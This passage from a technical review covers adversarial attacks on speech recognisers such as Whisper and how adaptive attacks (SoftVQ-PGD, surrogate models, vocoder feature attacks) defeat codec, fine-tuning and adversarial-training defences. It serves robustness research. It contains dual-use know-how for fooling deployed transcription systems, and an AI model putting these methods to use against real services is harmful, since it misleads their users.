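An attacker can easily average over PVP's three formats because each one gives a usable gradient, unlike neural audio codecs, which compress speech with trained networks. Prescott and colleagues tested three of these codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, as a filter in front of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0.

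An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector. The codec then replaces that vector with the nearest entry, or codeword, from a stored list called a codebook. A second codebook approximates whatever the first one missed, a third approximates what is still missing, and so on:

$$q_k = \arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{C}_k} \|r_k - e\|_2, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the $k$-th codebook and $r_1$ is the encoder's output. A decoder rebuilds the waveform from the sum of the chosen codewords. The number of codebooks is the codec's depth. A shallow codec discards a lot of detail, which may include the adversarial perturbation, but it also damages the speech.

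Intermediate codec depths worked best against PGD that ignored the codec, because very shallow codecs lost too much speech and deep ones let more of the attack through. The middle columns below give Whisper's WER under that attack and under an adaptive attack that combined BPDA with eight EOT draws per step. Depths are in brackets.

| Codec | PGD ignoring the codec, $\epsilon$ = 0.001 | BPDA and EOT, $\epsilon$ = 0.005 | BPDA and EOT, $\epsilon$ = 0.01 | BPDA and EOT, $\epsilon$ = 0.02 |
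|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 104.7% | 107.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 32.6% | 55.1% |
| EnCodec (6) | 10.5% | 7.1% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| DAC (6) | 11.1% | 7.0% | 8.7% | 16.1% |
| Mimi (32) | 8.9% | 7.0% | 10.8% | 23.2% |

At $\epsilon$ = 0.005, Whisper had a WER of 77% undefended and a far lower one with each of the three neural codecs, but the adaptive attack on the codecs must have been searching badly. It caused fewer errors with all three than the attack that ignored the codec did at a fifth of the budget. An adaptive attacker could have used the weaker attack's noise and reached a WER of about 10%. The adaptive tests used 500 of the original 1,000 recordings, which is unlikely to explain the gap for EnCodec and DAC.

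### Why the identity gradient misleads

As with rounding, the true gradient through a codebook is zero almost everywhere, so BPDA passes the gradient through unchanged, as if the codec were the identity function. This is a close approximation for rounding but a less accurate one for a neural codec, which moves values further and in directions that depend on where the codewords are.

An attacker who uses the identity gradient can miss a perturbation that would raise the loss. Suppose the encoder's output has two coordinates and starts at (0, 0), the codebook contains only (0, 0) and (1, 0.2), and the recogniser's loss rises with the second coordinate. An attacker following the identity gradient raises only the second coordinate, and the nearest codeword doesn't change until that coordinate reaches 2.6. Moving straight towards the other codeword would change it after a distance of 0.51. With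 a budget of 1, the attacker following the identity gradient never raises the loss.

EOT doesn't correct this. Prescott and colleagues added slight random noise to the audio on each draw to smooth over the jumps between codewords. In the example, some draws might land on the second codeword, but the loss slopes the same way there, so the gradient from every draw still points in the same wrong direction. Their preliminary tests on 50 recordings are consistent with this, since changing the number of draws, the amount of noise or the number of steps didn't alter the overall pattern. Such stability normally suggests that an attack has found most of the adversarial examples that exist.

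MP3 behaved very differently, with a WER of 105% under the adaptive attack at $\epsilon$ = 0.01, which is worse than Whisper without any defence. One plausible reason is that MP3 keeps the parts of the waveform it encodes roughly in place, so the identity function approximates it better than it approximates a neural codec, whose decoder generates a new waveform that mainly has to sound similar.

### Soft assignment

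To get a more informative gradient, Prescott and colleagues replaced the choice of one codeword with a weighted average of all of them during the attack. They call the resulting attack SoftVQ-PGD. Codeword $e_j$ gets the weight

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|r - e_j\|_2^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_\ell \exp\!\big(-\|r - e_\ell\|_2^2/\tau\big)}$$

and the output is $\sum_j w_j e_j$. The weights change smoothly with $r$, so the attacker can differentiate through the codebooks as well as the encoder and decoder. In the two-codeword example, moving towards (1, 0.2) increases that codeword's weight and so raises the loss. The gradient now points straight at the other codeword.

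The temperature $\tau$ controls how far the averaging spreads. At $\tau$ = 1, the second codeword in the example has a weight of 26%, enough for its influence to show clearly in the gradient. At $\tau$ = 0.1 its weight is only 0.003%, so the averaging is close to the real codec but leaves almost no gradient. Prescott and colleagues therefore lowered $\tau$ from about 1 to 0.1 over the course of the attack. They always scored the finished recording on the real codec.

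SoftVQ-PGD raised the loss much more than BPDA with EOT did. At $\epsilon$ = 0.005, it generally caused the highest WER of the three attacks, with the biggest increases at shallow and intermediate depths. It didn't use EOT and took 100 gradients per recording, compared with 800 for BPDA with EOT.

The best depth also changed under SoftVQ-PGD. WER often fell or levelled off as the codec got deeper, although DAC with Whisper was an exception. This makes sense if the attacker can shape noise to survive the codec at any depth, because discarding detail then removes less of the attack but still damages the speech. Prescott and colleagues plot these WERs but don't tabulate them, so it is hard to say how much protection the codecs still gave compared with no defence.

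The paper's conclusion changed between versions. The first version's abstract said that the codecs' gains persisted under adaptive attacks. The later abstract says that SoftVQ-PGD largely removes the advantage of intermediate depths, and that BPDA with EOT can overestimate robustness. A defender who chose a codec depth from the earlier results would have relied on tests against a weak attack.

SoftVQ-PGD probably isn't the strongest attack either. Prescott and colleagues used one temperature schedule for every codec, although the same temperature can be sharp for one codec and blurry for another, depending on the scale of its vectors. They say their results aren't worst-case estimates.

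### What an EOT test can establish

A successful EOT attack shows conclusively that a defence can be fooled, even if the attack method is flawed. The 100 recordings that fooled PVP in every format are an example. A failed EOT attack is evidence of robustness only if the individual gradients were accurate. Adding draws doesn't test their accuracy, so AudioPure's flat EOT curve doesn't by itself show that AudioPure is robust.

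Researchers could check the gradients directly. Take a recording $x$, move it by a small step $\Delta$ in the direction that the attack recommends, and measure the average loss before and after, using fresh random draws. If the estimated gradient $\hat g$ is accurate, then

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x+\Delta)),y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] \approx \hat g \cdot \Delta$$

Olivier and Raj's retrained recogniser only adds noise, so the predicted and actual changes in loss should agree for small steps, given enough noise draws. In the two-codeword example, the identity gradient predicts a steady rise in the loss, but the actual loss doesn't change. Prescott and colleagues found the problem in a similar way, by tracking how far each attack had raised its own objective.

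Passing this check would show that the low error rate isn't due to the attacker following an incorrect gradient. It wouldn't rule out a stronger attack, because a gradient that is correct at every step can still lead to a poor local maximum. For codecs, estimating the gradient from queries alone, as FAKEBOB does, could provide a further check on a few recordings, though an accurate estimate over 160,000 audio samples would need a very large number of queries.

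## Large pretrained recognisers fine-tuned against attacks from their public base model

Nafez and colleagues found that keeping a fine-tuned recogniser private gives it little protection when the model it was fine-tuned from, called the base model, is public. An outsider can't run a white-box attack on the private recogniser, but can compute noise on the base model that may transfer to it. Their defence, TransferBreaker, is designed to stop this transfer. It works well against noise from the base model, but much less well against an attacker who knows about the defence.

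### Fine-tuning leaves the old weaknesses in place

Nafez and colleagues used four pretrained models: Whisper-medium, Whisper-large-v3-turbo, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 with about 300 million parameters, and MMS-1B, a CTC model with about a billion parameters that supports over 1,000 languages. They fine-tuned each one on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, and tested it on about four hours.

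The main attack is PGD with momentum at an SNR of 27 dB. It takes 50 steps and halves the step size whenever ten steps pass without an increase in the loss. The noise sounds like a steady hiss, faintly audible in the pauses between words.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the average WER was 16.4% on clean speech and 92.6% with adversarial noise computed on the base model. When Nafez and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, the WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%.

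Olivier and Raj had found the same weakness in 2022. They took two wav2vec 2.0 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained encoder and attacked each with noise computed on the other. At 25 dB, the WERs were 80% and 84%. They also attacked the pretrained encoder without a transcript, by choosing noise that changed its internal representation as much as possible. At 30 dB, this noise raised the WERs of the two fine-tuned models to 29% and 49%, but a larger wav2vec 2.0 with its own pretraining stayed at 3.4%. Fine-tuning had evidently left much of the encoder's behaviour unchanged.

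Under attack, Whisper's decoder may repeat text or output fluent sentences unrelated to the audio. In one Portuguese example, a sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late was transcribed as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. Nothing in that transcript would show a reader that it was wrong. CTC models can't keep generating text this way, because their output is tied to the audio frames. They tend to break words into misspelt fragments, which can still push WER above 100%.

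### Training on the base model's noise

Standard adversarial fine-tuning computes new noise on the current version of the model at every update. TransferBreaker's main component, base adversarial fine-tuning (Base-AFT), instead computes the noise on the frozen public model and trains the private model to transcribe the recording correctly despite the noise.

In the linear approximation, standard adversarial training penalises the total size of the input gradient, while Base-AFT penalises only part of it. Write $g_b$ and $g_t$ for the gradients of the base model and of the private model, called the target, and $L_t$ for the target's loss. To first order, the strongest noise against the base model is $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g_b)$, so the goal of Base-AFT becomes

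$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L_t(x) + \epsilon \sum_i g_{t,i}\,\text{sign}(g_{b,i})\Big]$$

Positive and negative terms in this sum can cancel, so the target can remain very sensitive to noise in other directions. Nafez and colleagues argue that this narrower goal is an advantage, because protecting a large recogniser against every possible noise constrains it too much, and an attacker limited to the base model could never find most of those noises.

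Base-AFT also resembles training on stored attacks. The base model never changes and the attack always starts from zero noise, so a given recording should get the same noise in every epoch, apart from rounding. Joshi and colleagues' denoiser was trained on stored attacks and failed once the attacker took it into account.

### Mixed gradients and a penalty inside the encoder

TransferBreaker therefore also trains on noise that works against both models. At step $j$ of an $n$-step attack, it combines their gradients:

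$$g_j = (1-w_j)\,\frac{g_b}{\|g_b\|_1} + w_j\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}, \qquad w_j = \frac{j}{2n}$$

Over the ten steps used in training, the target's share rises from 5% at the first step to 50% at the last. Dividing each gradient by its total size stops the larger one from dominating, which matters because adversarial training tends to shrink the target's gradients. Nafez and colleagues call this method HybridGrad. It should find noise that starts from the base model's weaknesses and also exploits those the target still shares.

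The last component limits how far the noise can move the encoder's output. If $h_b$ and $h_t$ are the encoder outputs of the base and target models, each with $d$ values, the full training objective is

$$L(f_t(x),y) + \lambda_1 L(f_t(x+\delta),y) + \frac{\lambda_2}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

with $\lambda_1$ = 4 and $\lambda_2$ = 2.5. For each update, a virtual coin toss decides whether $\delta$ is base-model noise or mixed-gradient noise. Computing both every time lowered Polish Whisper-medium's WER under base-model attack only from 24.2% to 23.8%, and nearly doubled the training time.

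The penalty compares the target's output for the attacked recording with the base model's output for the clean one. Using the target's own clean output as the reference also worked, but less well. For Polish Whisper-medium, the WER under base-model attack was 28.4% without the penalty, 26.6% with the target's own output as the reference and 24.2% with the base model's.

A larger reduction in encoder movement doesn't always bring a larger reduction in errors. On Polish, the penalty reduced the estimated movement about threefold in wav2vec 2.0 and lowered WER by 1.7 points. In Whisper-medium, it reduced the movement only 1.7-fold but lowered WER by 4.2 points. The direction of the movement probably matters as well as its size.

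### The average results

These are averages over all four models and three languages. The attacker computed the noise on the base model.

| Fine-tuning | Clean WER | WER under attack | Character error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% | 48.3% |
| Standard adversarial | 20.3% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% | 9.0% |

TransferBreaker beats standard adversarial fine-tuning on both clean and attacked speech. With only about 2.5 hours of Finnish data, it cut Whisper-medium's WER under attack from 96.3% to 26.0%, while clean WER rose from 15.8% to 17.6%.

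The defended models were also more accurate on speech with telephone-style compression. On compressed Polish speech, Whisper-medium had a WER of 15.6% with TransferBreaker and 17.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, although the ordinarily fine-tuned model was more accurate on uncompressed speech.

Nearly all of the improvement over standard adversarial fine-tuning comes from Base-AFT. Across the nine model-language combinations with results for each method, the average WER under attack was 42.6% for standard adversarial fine-tuning, 27.3% for Base-AFT alone and 28.4% for TransferBreaker. This test favours Base-AFT because training and testing both use noise from the same public model. The attacker takes more steps in testing and the recordings are new, but the noise still exploits the weaknesses that the defender trained against.

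### One model as the attacker learns more

Nafez and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the defence by training a surrogate with the defender's procedure on Multilingual LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They also trained a closer surrogate on the target's training data, changing only the random seed, and ran a white-box attack on the target itself. All the attacks below used 27 dB noise on Polish Whisper-medium.

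| Source of the noise | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial | Base-AFT | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.6% | 12.9% | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Public base model | 86.7% | 44.0% | 22.4% | 24.2% |
| Surrogate, different data | – | – | 57.6% | 44.1% |
| Surrogate, same data | – | – | – | 48.6% |
| Target itself (white-box) | – | 57.0% | 65.8% | 57.5% |

Base-AFT has the lowest WER under the base-model attack but the highest under the white-box attack. An attacker using a defence-aware surrogate can raise its WER by 35 points without access to the target's weights or training data. The same kind of attacker raises TransferBreaker's WER by 20 points, and TransferBreaker does no better than standard adversarial fine-tuning against a white-box attack.

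The attacks rank in the expected order, with white-box noise doing the most harm, so this comparison shows no sign of gradient masking.

### Overlapping weaknesses

The linear approximation also helps explain this pattern. An attacker who computes noise on some source model $s$ uses $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g_s)$, which raises the target's loss by about

$$\epsilon \sum_i g_{t,i}\,\text{sign}(g_{s,i}) = \epsilon\,\|g_t\|_1\,(2a-1)$$

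Here $a$ is the share of the target's total gradient that falls on audio samples where the two gradients have the same sign. In a white-box attack, $a$ is 1. If the attacker can learn nothing about the target from the source, $a$ is about one half and the noise does almost no harm.

A defender can thus reduce the damage by making the target's gradients smaller or less aligned with the source's. Suppose a recording has two samples and the base model's gradient is (3, 1), so noise computed from the base model raises both samples by $\epsilon$. Standard adversarial training might leave the target with a gradient of (0.8, 0.8), in which case the base-model noise and a white-box attack both raise the loss by 1.6$\epsilon$. Base-AFT might leave a gradient of (2, −2). The base-model noise then leaves the loss unchanged, because the effects of the two samples cancel, but a white-box attack raises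 it by 4$\epsilon$.

A surrogate trained with Base-AFT starts from the same public weights as the target and learns to resist the same noise. It could easily end up with a gradient such as (1.5, −2.5), whose signs match the target's, so its noise would be as harmful as that of a white-box attack. Real surrogates match the target less closely, so their attacks are more harmful than those from the base model but less harmful than white-box attacks.

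*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a geometric version of this idea. Adversarial examples tend to fill large connected regions, and two models' regions are more likely to overlap when they have more dimensions. Two small networks that recognised handwritten digits shared a region with 25 dimensions. Base-AFT trains against only one noise per recording, so it is unlikely to remove such a region completely.

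The same work considers the pessimistic hypothesis that a model can resist transferred attacks only if it also resists white-box ones, and gives a counterexample. Base-AFT fits the counterexample as long as the attacker uses only the base model, but the hypothesis looks closer to the truth once the attacker can train a good surrogate.

Olivier and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between pretrained recognisers to overlapping learned features. This suggests why good surrogates are easy to make, since two models fine-tuned from the same public encoder start with all their features in common.

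### Which components resist a surrogate?

Nafez and colleagues tested several versions of the defence against surrogates for three models, in Polish and Portuguese. Averaging their results over the six combinations of model and language shows what each component contributes.

| Training | Clean WER | Base-model attack | Surrogate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
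| Base-AFT | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Base-AFT and encoder penalty | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| Base-AFT and standard adversarial | 16.5% | 28.9% | 45.2% |
| Base-AFT and mixed gradients | 15.9% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Robustness to surrogate attacks depends mainly on training with the target's own gradients. Adding standard adversarial training to Base-AFT lowered WER under surrogate attack by 11 points. Using mixed gradients instead lowered it by less than one further point, though it helped more on clean speech and against base-model attacks.

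TransferBreaker's lead over standard adversarial fine-tuning shrinks from 14 points under base-model attack to 2 under surrogate attack. That 2-point lead could easily come from variation between training runs. Nafez and colleagues give no error bars because repeating the training would have taken too much computing time, but another of their experiments, which compared three ways of weighting the two gradients in the mixed attack, suggests that the variation may be large. On Polish Whisper-medium under surrogate attack, gradually shifting weight towards the target gave a WER of 44.1%, shifting it the other way gave 44.8%, and constant equal weights gave 49.0%. There is no obvious reason for equal weights to do so much worse than either schedule, so some of that gap may be variation between runs.

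### How close can a surrogate get?

Training the surrogate on the target's own data added 4.4 or 4.5 points to WER in all four cases (Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese). The white-box attack added another 8 to 9 points. Nafez and colleagues conclude that surrogate attacks are weaker than white-box attacks even with the same training data, because training runs with different random seeds produce models with somewhat different weaknesses.

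This holds for a single surrogate, but an attacker can train several and look for noise that works on all of them. Nafez and colleagues ran MI-CWA, an ensemble attack, on six checkpoints from one surrogate's training run. It used about 12 times as much computation as the attack on a single surrogate and raised Polish Whisper-medium's WER from 44.1% to 46.4%. Because the checkpoints came from the same run, they presumably shared many peculiarities. Six surrogates trained from different seeds would better test whether the remaining gap can be closed.

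All these attackers also build their noise without querying the target. Many real services return a transcript for any recording a customer uploads. An attacker could use those transcripts to train a surrogate that is closer to the target, or submit several noisy versions of a recording and keep the one whose transcript has the most errors. Nafez and colleagues' results don't cover either strategy.

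In image recognition, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) used about 20,000 comparisons between surrogate and target models to study attackers with varying knowledge of the target, such as its pretrained weights or fine-tuning method. A similar study of speech recognisers could show which training details an organisation most needs to keep secret.

### Other attacks, including a form of EOT

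Nafez and colleagues ran several other attacks against TransferBreaker to check that their main attack wasn't too weak. The attacks in this table all use noise computed on the base model and transferred to the target.

| Attack | Whisper-medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper-medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack, 50 steps | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
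| Plain PGD, 1,000 steps | 22.5% | 23.8% | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner, untargeted | 23.5% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 29.4% |
| Adapted AutoAttack | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.4% | 28.7% |
| Main attack with random transformations | 26.0% | 26.3% | 24.9% | 34.3% |

AutoAttack needed adapting because two of its four parts rely on class scores or a decision boundary, which a transcript doesn't have. The remaining two are a form of PGD that sets its step size automatically and a random search that changes square patches of the spectrogram and converts them back into sound.

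The 50-step main attack usually did slightly more harm than the 1,000-step one, but for a transferred attack this is weak evidence that 50 steps are enough. Extra steps raise the loss on the base model, possibly by exploiting details that the target doesn't share. On Portuguese Whisper-medium, the longer attack gave a WER 3.6 points higher than the main attack. The table also lists each attack separately, and taking the most harmful noise for each recording would give a higher WER than any row.

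The attack with random transformations did 1.4 to 3.2 points more harm than the main attack in all six combinations of model and language. At each step, it applies one mild change to the audio, such as a time shift, a little noise, a frequency filter or a slight pitch change, and computes the gradient through it. It adapts a method from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), which randomly resized and padded images to stop the adversarial noise from overfitting the source model.

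This is effectively EOT with one draw per step, and momentum averages the gradients across steps. With momentum at 0.9, as in training, this reduces random variation about as much as averaging 19 draws would, provided the underlying gradient changes slowly. The attack takes 50 steps, as many as the main attack, so its advantage can't come from computing more gradients.

The noise only has to work on a different model, so averaging can help by removing features specific to the source model, even if PGD had already found the worst noise for that model. The advantage of averaging therefore isn't evidence that the base model's gradients were masked, either.

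Using more random transformations per step might strengthen the attack further. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Gradient Refining* (2021) proposed averaging the gradients from several transformations at each step, because a single one can add misleading gradients as well as useful variety. TransferBreaker has not been tested against that version.

Nafez and colleagues attacked the targets directly only with the main 50-step attack. They didn't repeat this white-box test with 1,000 steps, random restarts, the adapted AutoAttack or random transformations. The 57.5% WER is therefore a lower bound on what a white-box attacker can cause. A longer attack might show a larger difference between TransferBreaker and standard adversarial fine-tuning, which are within 0.6 points of each other in all four white-box comparisons. All of these attacks add noise to the waveform, so the results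 don't cover attacks that change speech features.

### The cost of training

Nafez and colleagues measured training time on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090, with about 30 hours of Polish speech.

| Fine-tuning | Whisper-medium, hours per epoch | Whisper-medium, peak memory | wav2vec 2.0, hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 17.2 GB | 0.14 |
| Standard adversarial | 2.91 | 18.9 GB | 1.00 |
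| TransferBreaker | 5.20 | 21.7 GB | 1.80 |

TransferBreaker takes about 1.8 times as long as standard adversarial fine-tuning and 12 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't slow the finished recogniser. Half of its updates use mixed gradients, which need a gradient from both models at every attack step. The penalty also requires running the base model on the clean recording.

Four epochs of training Whisper-medium took 20.8 hours with TransferBreaker and 11.6 hours with standard adversarial fine-tuning. Even with twice as many epochs, which would take about 23 hours, the standard method was still far behind TransferBreaker under attacks from the base model. But TransferBreaker leads by an average of only 2 points under surrogate attacks, so a fair comparison there would need equal training times.

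Base-AFT alone could be much faster than these figures suggest. Its noise doesn't depend on the target, so the defender could compute it once and save it. For 30 hours of audio, the noise would take up only about 3.5 GB at 16 bits per sample.

An attacker also needs few resources. Training a surrogate on a similar amount of speech would take about a day on the same graphics card, and the base model, the code and suitable recordings are all public. Against an attacker who does this, TransferBreaker's relevant WER on Polish Whisper-medium is at least 44%, rather than 24%.

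### The comparison with image recognition

Nafez and colleagues respond to the high WER under surrogate attacks by pointing out that such attacks are nearly white-box, and that white-box robustness remains unsolved even in image recognition. They cite ImageNet accuracies of about 88% on clean images for the best ordinary classifier, and 77% on clean images and 58% under attack for the best robust one.

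*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supports the general point with newer figures, comparing the adversarially trained classifiers listed on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust ImageNet model classified 78.8% of images correctly when they were clean and 62.1% under attack, while the best ordinary classifier got 91.0% of clean images right. RobustBench had no model newer than 2024, so better robust models may exist, but a large gap between them and ordinary classifiers would probably remain.

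Speech recognition still looks further from a solution than image classification. The top ImageNet model keeps about four fifths of its correct answers under attack. The WER of Polish Whisper-medium with TransferBreaker rises from 12.0% to 57.5% under attack, so it loses roughly half of the words it would otherwise get right, if few of the errors are insertions. This comparison is rough because the noise budgets aren't equivalent and, as Nafez and colleagues note, WER adds up errors across a whole sentence.

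The image results also come from stronger tests than the speech results. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report results for four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack. Every model's accuracy was 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. TransferBreaker's white-box scores come from 50 steps of one attack, so the true gap between speech and images may be wider.

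TransferBreaker is not robust to white-box attacks, but such robustness is hard to achieve, so this failure is not a good reason to dismiss it. Standard adversarial fine-tuning is about as vulnerable to these attacks and takes little more than half as long to train. The reasons to choose TransferBreaker are therefore its much greater robustness to attackers who use only the base model and its lower WER on clean speech.

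## Attacks that change speech features instead of adding noise

Adversarial training usually prepares a recogniser for small noise added to the waveform. In 2026, Liao and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small with speech that a neural network had rebuilt from slightly altered features. On English, the four models had word error rates of 8% to 10% under PGD and 67% to 71% under the feature attack. This comparison is more useful for deciding how to evaluate a defended recogniser than for judging whether adversarial training withstands the noise it trains on.

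### How the attack changes the sound

The attack uses two existing networks and leaves both unchanged. WavLM, a speech model pretrained without transcripts, turns a recording $x$ into a sequence of feature vectors $E(x)$ that describe the sounds in each short frame. A vocoder $V$ turns features back into a waveform. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the features in between:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x)+\delta\big), \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|E(x)\|_2} \le \rho = 0.1$$

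The change can therefore be at most a tenth as large as the features. The attack optimizes $\delta$ to make the correct transcript unlikely, and a second term in its objective penalizes jitter between frames and excess energy above 6,000 Hz.

This budget doesn't directly limit the change to the waveform, which can be large even when nobody could hear it. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by one sample, a sixteenth of a millisecond, gives an SNR of only about 8 dB if the difference from the original is counted as noise. A vocoder is designed to sound like the original, not to reproduce it sample by sample, so its output can easily differ from the original by far more than any cap used in training allows.

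Rebuilding the audio causes few of the errors by itself. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the objective that attacks the transcript, the undefended Whisper-small had a WER of 6.6% on the rebuilt speech, compared with 4.75% on the original recordings.

Earlier attacks also moved away from small added noise. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) presents an attack that changes the style of speech, and describes a predecessor, SMACK, that changes prosody (rhythm and intonation). Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, altered the internal code of an autoencoder to protect phone calls from automatic transcription. They tested this method against smoothing, lower sampling rates and other countermeasures, but not adversarial training. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec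 Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, altered a codec's internal representation and cut a spoken-command classifier's accuracy from 98.4% to 3.4%. They left defences in the codec's latent space to future work.

### Four defended models, attacked from outside

Liao and colleagues call their four training methods cross-entropy, decoding-trajectory, dynamic-margin-weighting and translation-invariant adversarial training. They cite work on image classifiers for these methods but don't give the noise budget used in training, so readers can't tell from the paper whether even the PGD noise in the tests was within that budget.

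The table gives WER on English speech from LibriSpeech and character error rate (CER) on Mandarin speech from AISHELL-1, a collection of read sentences.

| Attack | English, undefended | English, cross-entropy training | English, other three | Mandarin, undefended | Mandarin, cross-entropy training | Mandarin, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 5.70–5.86% | 6.29% | 5.51% | 5.22–5.87% |
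| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 8.13–9.80% | 69.01% | 15.08% | 14.86–17.39% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65% | 16.20% | 16.85–16.98% | 79.87% | 23.29% | 23.25–28.33% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84% | 30.29% | 30.91–39.14% | 80.36% | 31.26% | 31.90–40.39% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52% | 6.11% | 5.94–6.09% | 94.47% | 5.93% | 5.41–6.05% |
| Feature attack | 75.43% | 71.26% | 67.23–70.63% | 72.25% | 66.57% | 65.49–66.10% |

MI-FGSM is an iterative attack with momentum. VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from nearby points, similar to the averaging over slightly shifted inputs described earlier. Muting Whisper adds 0.64 seconds of noise before the speech to make Whisper transcribe nothing.

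Liao and colleagues computed every attack on an undefended Whisper-small and played the results to the defended models. The 8.69% therefore measures a transfer attack, and a white-box PGD attack on the same model would probably do much more harm. The VMI-FGSM results support this, since that attack was barely stronger than MI-FGSM on the undefended English model but nearly doubled the WER of the model trained with cross-entropy attacks. The noise cap appears to have been the same for both attacks, so the model looked robust to MI-FGSM in large part because the noise transferred poorly.

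PGD was also weak on the model it was computed on. Its cap of 0.02 allows noise only about 8 dB below speech of ordinary loudness, yet it produced a WER of just 61%. Olivier and Raj reached about 75% on Whisper-small with noise 35 dB below the speech. The test recordings differ, but much louder noise should have raised the WER more.

The feature attack wasn't adapted to the defended models either, so 71.26% is a lower bound on the harm such changes can do. Its search also seems to have missed the worst case. An attacker with fewer restrictions should be able to do at least as much harm, but removing the terms that discourage jitter and high-frequency energy lowered the WER as well as the sound quality.

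A defended model can withstand an unfamiliar kind of change. The muting prefix differs greatly from noise spread over the speech, but it had almost no effect on any of the four models, presumably because it depended on details of the original Whisper-small. The feature attack depends much less on those details. Without defences, Whisper-large had a WER of 53% under this attack, and CTC models based on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT had WERs of 42% and 40%. A different recogniser with no defence resisted the attack better than any adversarially trained Whisper-small did. This fits what Nafez and colleagues found with surrogate attacks, since a fine-tuned model keeps many weaknesses of its public base.

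The feature attack also worked against AudioPure, whose WER on English was 70.9%, compared with 8.4% under PGD. The Mandarin results for AudioPure are hard to trust, because its CER was 27.7% on clean speech but only 6.0% on speech with the muting prefix.

### Matching attacks by how they sound

Limits on changes to audio samples and to WavLM features have no common unit, so Liao and colleagues compared the attacks by sound quality. They used DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS, three neural networks that predict how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5. For each attack, they tried several settings on separate recordings, rejected those that scored below 2.5 on any of the three networks, and kept the most harmful of the rest.

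This sets a minimum quality but doesn't make the attacks sound equally good. The final NISQA scores were 3.71 for clean speech, 3.53 for the feature attack, 3.09 for PGD and 2.52 for both MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM. The feature attack degraded the audio least, so its better results didn't come from lower audio quality. But PGD reached the largest noise cap that Liao and colleagues tried while its quality was still well above the minimum, so it could have used louder noise.

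MI-FGSM's audio sounded worse than PGD's at the same perturbation limit, probably because momentum pushes more samples to that limit. Part of MI-FGSM's advantage on the defended models may therefore come from using more of the allowed noise.

If the attacker is limited by what a listener would notice, it makes more sense to compare attacks by how they sound than by norm. But the comparison is only fair if the automatic quality predictors are as accurate for vocoder artefacts as for hiss. In Jin and colleagues' tests, NISQA ranked the attacks in the same order as 49 listeners but understated the gap. NISQA gave their latent-space attack 2.45 and the best-sounding noise attack 1.71, while the listeners gave them 2.91 and 1.56. An error in the same direction would put the feature attack at a disadvantage in Liao and colleagues' comparison.

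Other researchers have found it difficult to choose a metric and have run separate studies on the question. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) had people rate speech altered with noise, changed features and environmental sounds, because earlier work had used different measures for different kinds of attack. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) collected 200 volunteers' ratings of 18,000 pairs of music clips, and argues that existing metrics should follow human judgement more closely.

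Liao and colleagues also ran a listening test with ten volunteers. The listeners heard no difference between the clean and attacked versions in 86% of pairs, and noticed no significant distortion in 92% of attacked clips played alone. Their transcripts had a WER of 5.47%.

The transcription result matters most because a change to speech features, unlike quiet noise, could turn one word into another, and a recogniser that wrote the new word would be right. The human WER of 5.47% shows that such word changes account for very little of the 71%. The test is less useful for ranking the attacks because it includes no results for the noise attacks and no score for pairs of identical clean clips.

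The feature attack also worked when played through a loudspeaker. Liao and colleagues played 100 attacked utterances in a room, recorded them with smartphones and got a WER of 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for clean speech played the same way. They didn't optimise the attack over simulated rooms, which EOT attacks on physical systems normally do. The errors seem to come from changes to broad features of the sound that an echo doesn't remove, but they didn't test a noise attack this way for comparison.

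### Did adversarial training fail?

Adversarial training optimizes a model only against the changes included in training. The digit classifier lost accuracy even when the attacker switched from capping the change to each sample to limiting the total energy of the noise, and the changes a vocoder makes differ much more from the training noise.

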